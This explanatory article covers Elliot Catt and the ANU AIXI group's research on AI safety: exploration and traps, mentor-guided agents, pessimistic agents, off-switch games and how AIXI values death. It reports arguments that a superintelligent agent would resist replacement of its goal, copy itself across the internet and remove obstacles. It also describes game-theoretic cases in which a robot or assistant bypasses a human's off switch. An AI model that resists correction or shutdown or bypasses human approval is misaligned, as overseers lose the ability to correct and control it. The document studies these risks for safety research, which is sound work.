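# Elliot Catt and the Australian National University's use of AIXI to study AI safety

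## What is AIXI, and how did Catt and his colleagues come to study safety with it?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that acts in a world it does not know beforehand and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. No computer can run AIXI, because its definition includes quantities that no program can calculate, but mathematicians can still prove theorems about it. During the 2010s, Hutter's group at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra began using such proofs to study the safety of very capable AI. Elliot Catt, who did his doctorate in the group between 2018 and 2022, took part in this work and later co-wrote the field's textbook. He has published few views on safety, most of them jointly with co-authors.

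### A loop of actions and rewards

AIXI belongs to a theory called universal artificial intelligence, which treats everything an agent does as a repeated exchange with its environment. At each step the agent chooses an action from a finite set. The environment, meaning whatever receives the action, returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A robot's environment would include the room and also the person who hands out the rewards. The history is the record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy gives the probability of each next action for every history, and an environment gives the probability of each observation and reward for every history and action.

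In Hutter's theory, an environment may respond to something the agent did a thousand steps ago. Most textbook treatments of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, instead assume that the present state of the world contains everything that matters for what happens next.

The agent's aim is a high total of future rewards, with a discount that sets how much each later reward counts. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, defines the value of a policy π in an environment ν at step t as

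V(π, ν) = (1/Γ) × E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γₜ is its discount factor. Γ is the sum of the discount factors from step t on, and dividing by it keeps the value between 0 and 1. E stands for the expected total, given the history so far, when π acts in ν. A designer can put almost any task into this form by choosing the rewards. For example, an agent rewarded only for winning at chess has to learn to play chess well.

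AIXI is Hutter's proposal for how an agent should act when it does not know its environment. If the agent did know its environment, it could compute the best policy, however long that took.

### Weighting every possible world

A sequence that begins 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9 could be the digits of π or of the fraction 355/113, which first differ at the eighth digit. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed keeping every explanation that fits the data and giving more weight to the simpler ones. Hutter extended this from predicting to acting.

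To do so he needed a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed general-purpose computer. AIXI considers every environment that a program could simulate. Its prior gives each one a starting weight of 2 to the power of −K, so each additional bit halves the weight. That weight is the chance of producing the shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit.

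As observations and rewards come in, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each environment by the probability that it gave to what actually happened. Environments that ruled out the observed events drop to zero, and those that predicted them well gain on the rest. The weighted blend of all the environments is the mixture ξ (the Greek letter xi). AIXI then follows the policy with the highest value in that mixture:

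AIXI = the policy π that maximises V(π, ξ)

In a simple example of the arithmetic, a machine has two buttons and the agent considers only three possible environments, whose program lengths are invented.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Share at the start | Share after "left" pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left always pays 1, right pays 0 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 4/7 | 0 |
| Right always pays 1, left pays 0 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2/7 | 4/5 |
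| Either button pays 1 or 0 on a fair coin toss | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/7 | 1/5 |

At the start, the expected reward from "left" is 4/7 plus half of 1/7, or about 0.64, against 0.36 for "right", so the agent presses left. If it gets no reward, the first environment is ruled out. This outcome had probability 1 in the second environment and 1/2 in the third, so their weights are now in the ratio 1/8 to 1/32, or four to one. The expected reward from "right" rises to 0.9, and the agent switches to "right".

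In this example both buttons are equally informative, so planning further ahead would not change the first choice. In general AIXI plans ahead and gives up some reward now for information that it expects to bring more reward later. It does not seek information for any other reason, and this limitation led the group to its theorem on exploration and survival.

Solomonoff proved a strong guarantee for pure prediction. If a computable process μ generates a sequence of bits, the expected sum of his predictor's squared errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most K(μ) × ln(2)/2, or about 35 for a process whose shortest program is 100 bits long. This is because the true process starts with a definite share of the weight, and whenever the mixture predicts worse than the true process does, Bayes' rule tends to move weight towards the true process. The weight can move only so far before the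 mixture's predictions agree with those of the true process.

The guarantee does not fully apply to an agent, which sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Catt's introductory chapter is imprecise about this. He writes that AIXI will eventually do as well as the best agent in any environment it considers, but a page later he cites a 2010 proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI with a fixed prior cannot do this in all computable environments.

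### Why no computer can run it

Finding the shortest program for an object requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. A computer can therefore find shorter and shorter programs for an object but cannot in general confirm that it has found the shortest. The length of the shortest program is called the object's Kolmogorov complexity, and AIXI needs it for infinitely many environments. Catt and Michael Norrish wrote the proof that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, along with proofs of other basic facts about it, in a form that the proof-checking program HOL4 could verify line by line.

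Researchers have built weaker agents that approximate AIXI. In 2022, Catt regarded MC-AIXI-CTW as the best direct approximation. It considers only environments in which the next observation depends on a fixed number of recent symbols, and it samples possible futures instead of working through all of them as AIXI would. AIXI itself serves as a standard of comparison, much as an exhaustive search of every chess game gave chess programmers something to approximate, even though nobody can carry out that search.

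### The group in Canberra

Hutter developed the theory during his six years at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland. He published a book on it in 2005 and then became a professor at ANU. His students and collaborators went on to examine what AIXI could and could not do. Jan Leike's 2016 thesis collected results on its limits, several of them proved with Hutter. One shows that some claims that AIXI is optimal are either trivial or depend on which general-purpose computer is used to define simplicity.

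Safety became prominent with Tom Everitt, whose 2018 thesis deals with agents that corrupt their own rewards. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) brought together scattered writing on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. It cited Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence for the concern about AGI safety, listed problems others had identified and surveyed proposed solutions. By then, Catt had already written a paper with Everitt, Hutter and others on whether a robot would let a human switch it off.

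Catt began his doctorate in July 2018 under Hutter and Joel Veness. Michael Cohen, who was working with Hutter on agents that explore, became Catt's main collaborator on questions close to safety. Cohen, Catt and Hutter published two papers, in 2019 and 2021. For each, Catt names the experimental section as his major contribution, which leaves the proofs mainly to Cohen and Hutter. Cohen also wrote a 2020 paper with Badri Vellambi and Hutter on agents that lack ambition outside their task. In his acknowledgements, Catt thanks Cohen for helping him understand AGI and safety.

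In Catt's thesis, only the last of the chapters that report new research is mainly about safety. It comes from his 2021 paper with Cohen. The rest of the thesis includes the work in HOL4. It also shows how to use a language model to translate the actions of very different tasks into one binary code, and that a Bayesian agent can in many settings learn as well from one-bit rewards as from finer ones.

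The group has since dispersed, mostly to companies that build advanced AI. *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* lists Hutter as an honorary professor at ANU and a senior researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, which he joined in 2019. Everitt is also a research scientist at DeepMind. Leike co-leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, after earlier posts at DeepMind and OpenAI, according to *Jan Leike*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Cohen took his doctorate at Oxford, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* lists him as a postdoctoral researcher under Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley.

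The most recent information about Catt's position comes from the author's note to the 2024 textbook, which describes him as a research scientist at DeepMind. ML Anthology's *Catt, Elliot*, an index of conference papers, lists seven items. He is first author of one, on a variant of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions, and several others concern what trained neural networks can learn. The newest is a 2024 study of networks that play chess. The index lists nothing from 2025 or 2026, but it also omits some of his earlier papers, so this is weak evidence that he has stopped publishing.

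Work on AIXI and safety has continued without Catt. Hutter gave the keynote on this subject at the 2024 Australian AI Safety Forum. A new organisation, AIXI Labs, inspired mainly by Cohen's research, aims to turn cautious variants of AIXI into safeguards for real systems.

### What Catt has said about general AI and its dangers

Catt wrote the opening chapter of the thesis alone, and it states his own position most clearly. He calls universal artificial intelligence a "viable and realistic approach" to the problem of AGI. He accepts that AIXI is out of reach, but he expects steadily better approximations of it to eventually produce a practical general intelligence, and theorems about AIXI to help guide that work.

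The theorems in the thesis do not establish this forecast. Catt lists the need for approximations more general than MC-AIXI-CTW among his open problems, and most of the thesis's experiments with universal agents use small grid worlds. The general-purpose systems that have appeared since 2022 grew out of large language models. The forecast has therefore not come true in the form he gave it, unless those models, which learn by predicting text, count in a loose sense as approximations of AIXI.

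His remarks on danger come in the next chapter, which is adapted from the introduction to a draft textbook by Catt, his fellow ANU doctoral student David Quarel, and Hutter. Catt declares a major contribution to every chapter of the book but does not say who wrote which passage, so the arguments should be attributed to all three. The published book, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), reverses the draft's author order and ends with full chapters on AGI safety and the philosophy of AI.

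The three begin with dangers that people already manage, such as nuclear weapons and viruses. A nuclear weapon has no autonomy, and people can disable it by removing its core. They admit that there have been close calls, as in 1961, when a bomber broke up over North Carolina and one of its bombs went through three of the four steps needed to detonate. But a bomb left alone does not go off, and neither a bomb nor a virus works out how to get around the precautions against it.

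Asbestos and leaded petrol are examples of another kind of danger. People used them for decades and regulated them only after they had caused harm. The authors think it would be too dangerous to learn about AGI this way, because a superintelligent agent with the wrong goal would soon be the dominant force in the world. They expect it to copy itself across the internet and remove whatever might stop it, possibly including people.

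Their central fear is that such an agent would protect its original goal. It judges every option by its current goal, and it would stop pursuing that goal if people replaced it, so it has a reason to prevent the replacement. A mistake in the original goal could then become permanent, and mistakes are easy to make. An agent told to maximise happiness might force electrical stimulation on people's brains, and one told to remove suffering could succeed by killing everything that can suffer.

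The reasoning is familiar from Bostrom and others. The authors don't prove it in these pages, although they write that the agent "will" do these things when "might" would be the safer claim. The reasoning requires an agent that can foresee the change and resist it. It also needs some adjustment to fit AIXI, which has no goal stored inside it for anyone to rewrite, since its rewards come from the environment. If its keepers decided to reward something else, AIXI would have no reason to object as long as it expected just as much reward afterwards. But it does have reason to protect its supply of reward, and Everitt took up that problem.

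The authors propose using AIXI as a model of how an AGI will act, even while nobody knows how such a system would work inside, and do not conclude that safe AGI is hopeless. They defend the method by comparing it with space flight, where idealised models came before the rockets. Hutter argues similarly in the abstract of his 2024 keynote, included in *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, that a very intelligent agent can be expected to act to further its goals, and that researchers can use AIXI to study the resulting hazards rigorously.

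The comparison with rockets is only partly reassuring, because a rocket obeys the same laws of motion as the model on paper, while it is not known whether a trained AI system maximises expected reward in anything like the way AIXI does. AIXI Labs believes that agents which learn continually and plan far ahead become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful, but acknowledges that this claim still needs a rigorous argument. One of its founders provisionally makes a weaker claim, that AIXI is the simplest model in which the problems of aligning a superintelligence appear.

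## Can an agent explore enough to learn everything and still survive?

AIXI explores only when it expects the information to increase its reward, so a bad prior can keep it from learning about its environment. Hutter's group studied this problem and then designed agents that explore more. But in a dangerous world, enough exploration will destroy those agents.

### How a prior can stop AIXI exploring

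*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to build a prior that makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy, even pressing the same button forever. The prior puts most of its weight on one environment, which behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior because the threat of losing all future reward makes the agent treat the policy as dogma.

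Bayes' rule cannot correct the belief while the agent obeys, because the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture then predict the same observations. The agent could test the threat only by disobeying, and it expects too little value from disobeying to try. If the builder of the prior sets a threshold of 0.01, the threatening environment keeps about 99% of the weight, and AIXI follows the policy for as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so. For example, if the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the policy predicts only every third bit correctly, AIXI scores one third, which is less than the half it would average by guessing at random.

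This prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, as the theory requires. It is equivalent to measuring simplicity on a different general-purpose computer. With a threshold of 0.01, ordinary programs need at most about seven extra bits to run on that computer. In pure prediction, changing the computer adds only a constant to the number of errors, but Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. They considered the computers behind their bad priors unnatural but knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

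The same paper undid two older claims for AIXI. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but every policy has this property. For any two policies that differ, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the first policy's choice at a point where they differ, and 0 forever after the second's. AIXI was also supposed to have the highest score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. This holds only if AIXI and the measure use the same computer to define simplicity. Otherwise AIXI can score close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum.

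A less contrived prior can also end exploration. In an example from the 2021 paper by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, which Catt includes in his thesis, an agent chooses at each step between a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and a risky action that gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the possibility that the risky action never gives a reward, 1/4 to the rewards starting immediately, 1/12 to their starting one step later, and smaller and smaller probabilities to later starts. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it.

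Always playing safe has a value of 0.5. Suppose the agent instead tries the risky action at the first step and returns to the safe one if it gets nothing. With probability 1/4, it receives a reward of 1 at every step. Otherwise, it misses one safe reward and gets the rest, which are worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Trying the risky action therefore has a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is higher than the value of always playing safe.

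If the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets no reward, that rules out every start date up to 100, and the probability that the risky action never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent has no reason to try again. If the risky action starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent will never find out and will miss half of the available reward from then on.

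### Inq, an agent that keeps exploring

In 2011 Tor Lattimore and Hutter had proposed a standard that excludes this kind of failure. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment μ, with probability 1,

V\*(μ) − V(π, μ) → 0 as time goes on

Here V(π, μ) is the value of the agent's policy from its current position, and V\*(μ) is the highest value any policy could get from there. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap between them, averaged over all the steps so far, goes to zero. Suppose one button gives a reward two thirds of the time and another gives the same reward one third of the time. A strongly optimal agent must press the better button with a probability that approaches 1, while a weakly optimal agent may keep having periods of pressing the worse button forever, as long as the fraction of its time they take up goes to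 zero.

Both definitions measure performance from the agent's current situation. An agent that destroys itself on the first step and gets 0 reward from then on meets both, because no policy could do better from there. Leike and Hutter had already pointed out that an agent could satisfy the weak standard by entering traps, which are situations it can never leave for better ones.

AIXI does not meet even the weak standard in all computable environments. Leike and Hutter listed the strong standard as impossible, but the proof they relied on covered only deterministic policies. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) found a randomised agent that meets the strong standard. Randomness helps because an agent can explore with probability 1/t at step t, so that it explores less and less often but never stops.

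Their agent is called Inq, for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Most of the time it chooses its actions as AIXI does. It also works out "expeditions", plans for the next m steps that it expects to teach it as much as possible. It measures learning by how far its weights on possible environments move, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At each step, the probability that Inq takes the next action of a given m-step expedition is the smaller of

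1/(m²(m + 1)) and η × (expected information gain)

where the designer sets the constant η. The cap 1/(m²(m + 1)) keeps the probabilities of all the expeditions from adding up to more than 1. Inq does not commit itself to an expedition in advance. It makes a fresh random choice at every step, so it completes long expeditions very rarely.

The proof relies on the finite entropy of Inq's prior, which limits the total information Inq can expect to gain in its lifetime. If the expected gain from the best m-step expedition kept returning above some fixed level, Inq would keep completing such expeditions and would eventually exceed that limit. The expected gain therefore shrinks to zero. Once Inq would learn almost nothing from even the most informative expedition, it can predict the results of any m-step plan and choose the best one. The argument requires that Inq does not become more and more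 farsighted over time, because it might then start to care about more distant consequences faster than it learns about them.

No computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so Inq is uncomputable, like AIXI. Catt suggests Inq may be even further from computable than AIXI, and lists the question as open.

Catt tested an approximation of Inq on small grids, where the agent moves between cells looking for a dispenser that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. He compared it with two weakly asymptotically optimal agents, Thompson sampling and BayesExp. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. BayesExp explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough.

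Averaged over 50 runs, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling on 10 × 10 grids. On 20 × 20 grids it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, probably because the agents planned only six steps ahead. Thompson sampling moved at random whenever it assumed the dispenser was further away than that, while Inq and BayesExp always had a reason to visit new cells. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that exploring such a grid well only requires visiting new places. The grids also had no traps, so the test could not show how much Inq's curiosity would harm it in a dangerous world.

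### Why trying everything ends badly

The theorem that Cohen, Catt and Hutter published in 2021 addresses the danger of exploring. It relies on the No Heaven Assumption, which says that near-maximal reward forever is out of reach in the true environment. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. Roughly, an event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to situations from which some computable plan has at least a fixed chance of causing it within a fixed number of steps.

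The main part of the proof shows that such an agent must try everything. Suppose the chance to carry out some plan keeps arising, but the agent carries it out only five times. Another computable environment is identical to the true one, except that a sixth attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent never makes a sixth attempt, so it cannot tell the two environments apart. In the second environment, it keeps passing up a value of 1 while its own value stays below 1 by a gap that does not close, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore make a sixth attempt, and by the same argument a seventh, without end. The No Heaven Assumption guarantees the gap, since an agent that already gets near-maximal reward would lose almost nothing by never making the sixth attempt.

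If a plan has a 1% chance of causing an event each time the agent tries it, the chance that the event has not happened after 500 attempts is 0.99 to the power of 500, which is below 1%, and it approaches zero with more attempts. The authors proved a slightly weaker version for weakly optimal agents, in which opportunities for the event may continue but take up a share of the agent's time that shrinks towards zero.

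Now let the event be "the agent is destroyed". An agent that keeps having opportunities to destroy itself will eventually do so by accident while exploring. It can avoid this only if its destruction becomes inaccessible, and the authors call such an agent incapacitated. They reason that a person or an autopilot with no way of getting destroyed must have lost most of its normal abilities. They admit that the word does not suit a chess program, which could never get destroyed in the first place. They leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any definition.

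In summarizing his thesis, Catt claims more than this. He writes in the abstract that an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated, "essentially it will die", and in the last chapter he claims a proof that all such agents become incapacitated. In these summaries he leaves out the No Heaven Assumption, although the authors note that the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without it. More importantly, he ignores that destruction can be inaccessible for harmless reasons. If an agent's world contains nothing lethal, or its keepers have removed every lethal hazard, the agent satisfies the theorem and may be as capable as ever. The theorem also sets no time by which anything must happen.

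Cohen discussed the result with readers in an online post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. One reader objected that the agent has to do well in every possible universe, including one where the laws of physics change tomorrow, while people know that this will not happen and can skip most of the experiments. Cohen agreed that people can be pretty sure about the laws of physics, but said that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

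Another reader asked why the lesson was not simply to use a Bayesian agent such as AIXI, which can decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Cohen answered that almost every policy is optimal for a Bayesian agent with some prior, so being Bayesian does not ensure that an agent strikes the right balance between learning and safety. Leike and Hutter had already found this problem. Cohen's own attitude to exploration is "Don't do it", and he would have a trusted person or program explore instead.

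### Leaving exploration to a mentor

The 2021 paper applies this advice in an agent called Mentee. When Mentee is not exploring, it maximises expected reward as AIXI does. To explore, it lets a mentor, who might be a human, choose its actions. It keeps one set of weights over possible environments and another over possible mentors. The more it expects to learn from a period of mentoring, the more likely it is to defer. Some other designs have a person watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. The paper warns that this person might not recognise a complicated and unfamiliar danger, even one they would never encounter if they were acting alone.

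The authors proved that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that Mentee's value eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's. The mentor need not be an expert, and Mentee may surpass it. The proof resembles the one for Inq. Mentee has only a finite amount to learn from its mentor, so it eventually predicts the results of following the mentor accurately and can do at least as well.

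These guarantees make Mentee's exploration as safe as the mentor is, but they do not protect the rest of its behaviour. Mentee may generalise badly from what it has seen and enter a trap while pursuing reward rather than exploring. The comparison with the mentor also starts from Mentee's current situation, so a trapped Mentee still meets the standard if the mentor could do no better from inside the same trap.

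Catt tested Mentee on 10 × 10 grids with traps. An agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step forever, so each step there cancelled the average reward from 40 steps at a dispenser. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into the traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps and, over 20 runs, collected more reward on average than the mentor and the other three agents.

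Mentee's win over the other three agents is hardly surprising, since only Mentee had a guide that knew where the traps were. Its win over the guide is more informative, because it shows that an agent can learn to be useful from a mentor that is safe but aimless. However, a human mentor would rarely know where all the traps are.

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, tried to protect the agent's other actions as well. Their agent ranks its world-models, the environments it considers possible, from most to least likely. Starting with the most likely, it selects models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. In the following example, with invented numbers, a robot can take its usual route or a new one.

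| World-model | Share of belief | Value of new route | Value of usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new route is a short cut | 80% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The new route ends at a cliff | 15% | 0 | 0.6 |
| The new route is a short cut with a view | 5% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

An agent that maximises expected reward takes the new route, which is worth 0.765 on average. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent must also consider the model with the cliff. The worst case for the new route is then 0, so the agent takes the usual route. With β = 0.75, it considers only the first model and takes the new route.

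Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates the value of following that mentor in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its probability of deferring goes to zero, as with Mentee.

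Their safety theorem goes beyond anything proved for Mentee. It covers any event that has never happened and that a program could detect within the computing limits set for the agent's world-models. If β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent will never be the first to cause that event. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof uses a copy of the true environment that is identical until the event happens and gives reward 0 forever afterwards. Before the event, the copy predicts everything as well as the true environment does, so evidence never lowers its relative weight. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models that the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or defers. The dogmatic prior used the same device, an untested threat of hell, to make AIXI follow an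 arbitrary policy, while here it stops the pessimistic agent from causing events that have never happened before.

The probability of success is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of the doomed copy. If that weight were one in a million, β would have to be within a hundred-millionth of 1 to keep the risk below 1%. A realistic world would probably start with far less weight. A higher β also makes the agent consider more bad scenarios, so it is more likely to defer to the mentor given the same history. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the weight of the true environment before the agent took over.

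The agent is intractable except with very simple sets of world-models, and its performance guarantees hold only in the limit. The theorem applies to welcome new events as well as disasters, but the agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to favour the better one.

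### Results since 2024

More recent work has given up some of this generality in return for stronger guarantees. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply these chances together. Small risks add up quickly, since a 99.9% chance of surviving each round gives only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand. They show that in general an algorithm must either keep asking its mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that would be learnable in a world without catastrophes, the agent's shortfall and its rate of asking can both go to zero.

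*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that also have to earn reward. They criticise guarantees like those for Mentee and the pessimistic agent for not counting losses from past disasters. Their own result compares the agent with its mentor over a whole run from the same starting point, so it counts everything the agent loses after falling into a trap. They proved that the total shortfall and the number of requests for help can both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

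To get this result, they assume that the present state contains everything relevant to the future, which AIXI's theory does not assume. They also assume that the agent can carry knowledge over between similar states. Their bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, the bound after a million steps averages about 0.03 per step when n = 1 and 0.53 when n = 10, so the guarantee is weak for complicated worlds.

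An agent without a mentor can sometimes protect itself by declining to act. In the model in *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025), abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives at most 1 and can lose any amount. An agent that abstains on unfamiliar inputs can still learn to do well if the inputs keep coming from one fixed source. If every input is far from anything it knows, it has no safe way to find out when acting would be better than abstaining.

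## Would such an agent accept being switched off and leave its reward alone?

Mentee and the pessimistic agent let a person take over when the agents expect to gain from it. But a person may want to switch a machine off precisely when the machine expects to lose by being switched off, so an off switch is reliable only if the machine has no reason to disable it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine has no such reason.

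### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims only to maximise the human's utility, but it is unsure what U is, while the human knows.

If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, because the human lets good actions through and stops bad ones. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, however confident it is that the action is good. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, and it does worse by waiting if the human might make a mistake. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car should not show an off switch to a toddler riding alone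 to preschool.

The original analysis of the off-switch game modelled human error with a formula in which errors become rarer as more is at stake, and it assumed that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs, Catt, Everitt and Hutter, 2017) aimed to remove both assumptions. It models the human as a rational player, as standard game theory requires. When there are only two choices, a human who makes the wrong one does exactly what a rational human with the opposite preferences would do, so the paper treats an erring human as one who sometimes maximises −U.

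This gives four cases. Let p be the probability that the action is good, g the average gain if it is good, and l the average loss if it is bad. The human decides correctly with probability q⁺ if the action is good and q⁻ if it is bad.

| Case | Probability | Robot acts alone | Robot defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action, human right | p × q⁺ | g | g |
| Good action, human wrong | p × (1 − q⁺) | g | 0 |
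| Bad action, human right | (1 − p) × q⁻ | −l | 0 |
| Bad action, human wrong | (1 − p) × (1 − q⁻) | −l | −l |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up gives

Acting alone = pg − (1 − p)l

Deferring = p(q⁺)g − (1 − p)(1 − q⁻)l

The paper's printed formulas are inconsistent. The main theorem has q⁻ where its proof has 1 − q⁻, and the theorem's version would penalise the robot for bad actions that the human correctly stops. The rule for comparing the two options omits the term pg and, taken literally, would never favour acting alone. These look like slips, since the theorem's proof leads to the formula above.

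Suppose p = 0.6 and g = l = 10. Acting alone is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the human is right 90% of the time in both cases, deferring is worth 5.4 − 0.4 = 5. If the human is right only 55% of the time, deferring is worth 3.3 − 1.8 = 1.5, and the robot acts alone. The break-even point is 60%, which is also the robot's own chance of being right when it acts. These are equal whenever g = l and the action is more likely good than bad. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good would therefore override a human who is right 98% of the time. The robot becomes less willing to defer as it becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

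Wängberg and colleagues conclude that the robot's choice depends on only these five numbers, whatever it believes and however the human errs. This fails if the human's errors depend on the stakes. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and the human judges it correctly 60% of the time when it is worth 1 and always when it is worth 19. The average gain is 10 and the average accuracy is 80%, so the formula gives deferring on a good action a value of 8. The true value is 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 19 = 9.8. Errors also depend on the stakes in the original game's formula for human error, so the five numbers do not cover even the case that the 2017 paper was meant to generalise. The original calculation avoids the problem by multiplying each possible U by the chance that the human would allow it before taking the average.

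### What the human does not know

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call the 2017 setting artificial. They find it counterintuitive to model a fallible person as someone who minimises their own utility, and they object that the robot never learns what the human wants. The objection to the modelling is mostly about interpretation, because with two options the probabilities are the same whether or not the person is modelled this way. The lack of learning matters more, because the 2017 model takes p, g and l as given, and a robot with bad estimates of them will defer at the wrong times.

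In their own version, the human first sends the robot some comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. From these the robot estimates the human's tastes and how unsure it should be about them. Then it decides whether to cook a new recipe, ask first or do nothing. The main conclusions of the original game still hold. If the human is rational, the robot never disables the switch, and if the human makes mistakes, it keeps the switch only if it is uncertain. But if asking carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never asks even a rational human, because the answer could not change its decision.

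In all these models the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025). In their example, an AI assistant has written code to delete some files. Only the human knows which of two versions of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

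| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code. Running it is worth an average of −1 on version 1.0, so the human refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so the human agrees. Always asking therefore averages 1 overall. The assistant does best by running legacy code without asking, which is worth 1 on average, and asking only about modern code. The human then allows modern code only on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. This plan averages 1.75 overall, and the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

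The human benefits from this under the game's payoffs. Garber and colleagues are still concerned, because those payoffs may leave out part of what people want. They also show that obvious remedies can backfire. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the human the full version number makes the assistant ask less often. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, there is always a best plan in which it defers every time. This may not help much with a system that knows far more than a person could take in.

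### How AIXI values its own death

The robot in these games tries to maximize the human's utility, whereas AIXI tries to maximize its own reward, so being switched off counts against its goal only through the reward it would miss. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that an agent of this kind can seek or avoid death depending on an apparently arbitrary choice of reward scale.

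Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop without producing another observation, so the probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, because an agent that receives no further observation can take no further action. They proved that an agent maximising expected reward treats this kind of death exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

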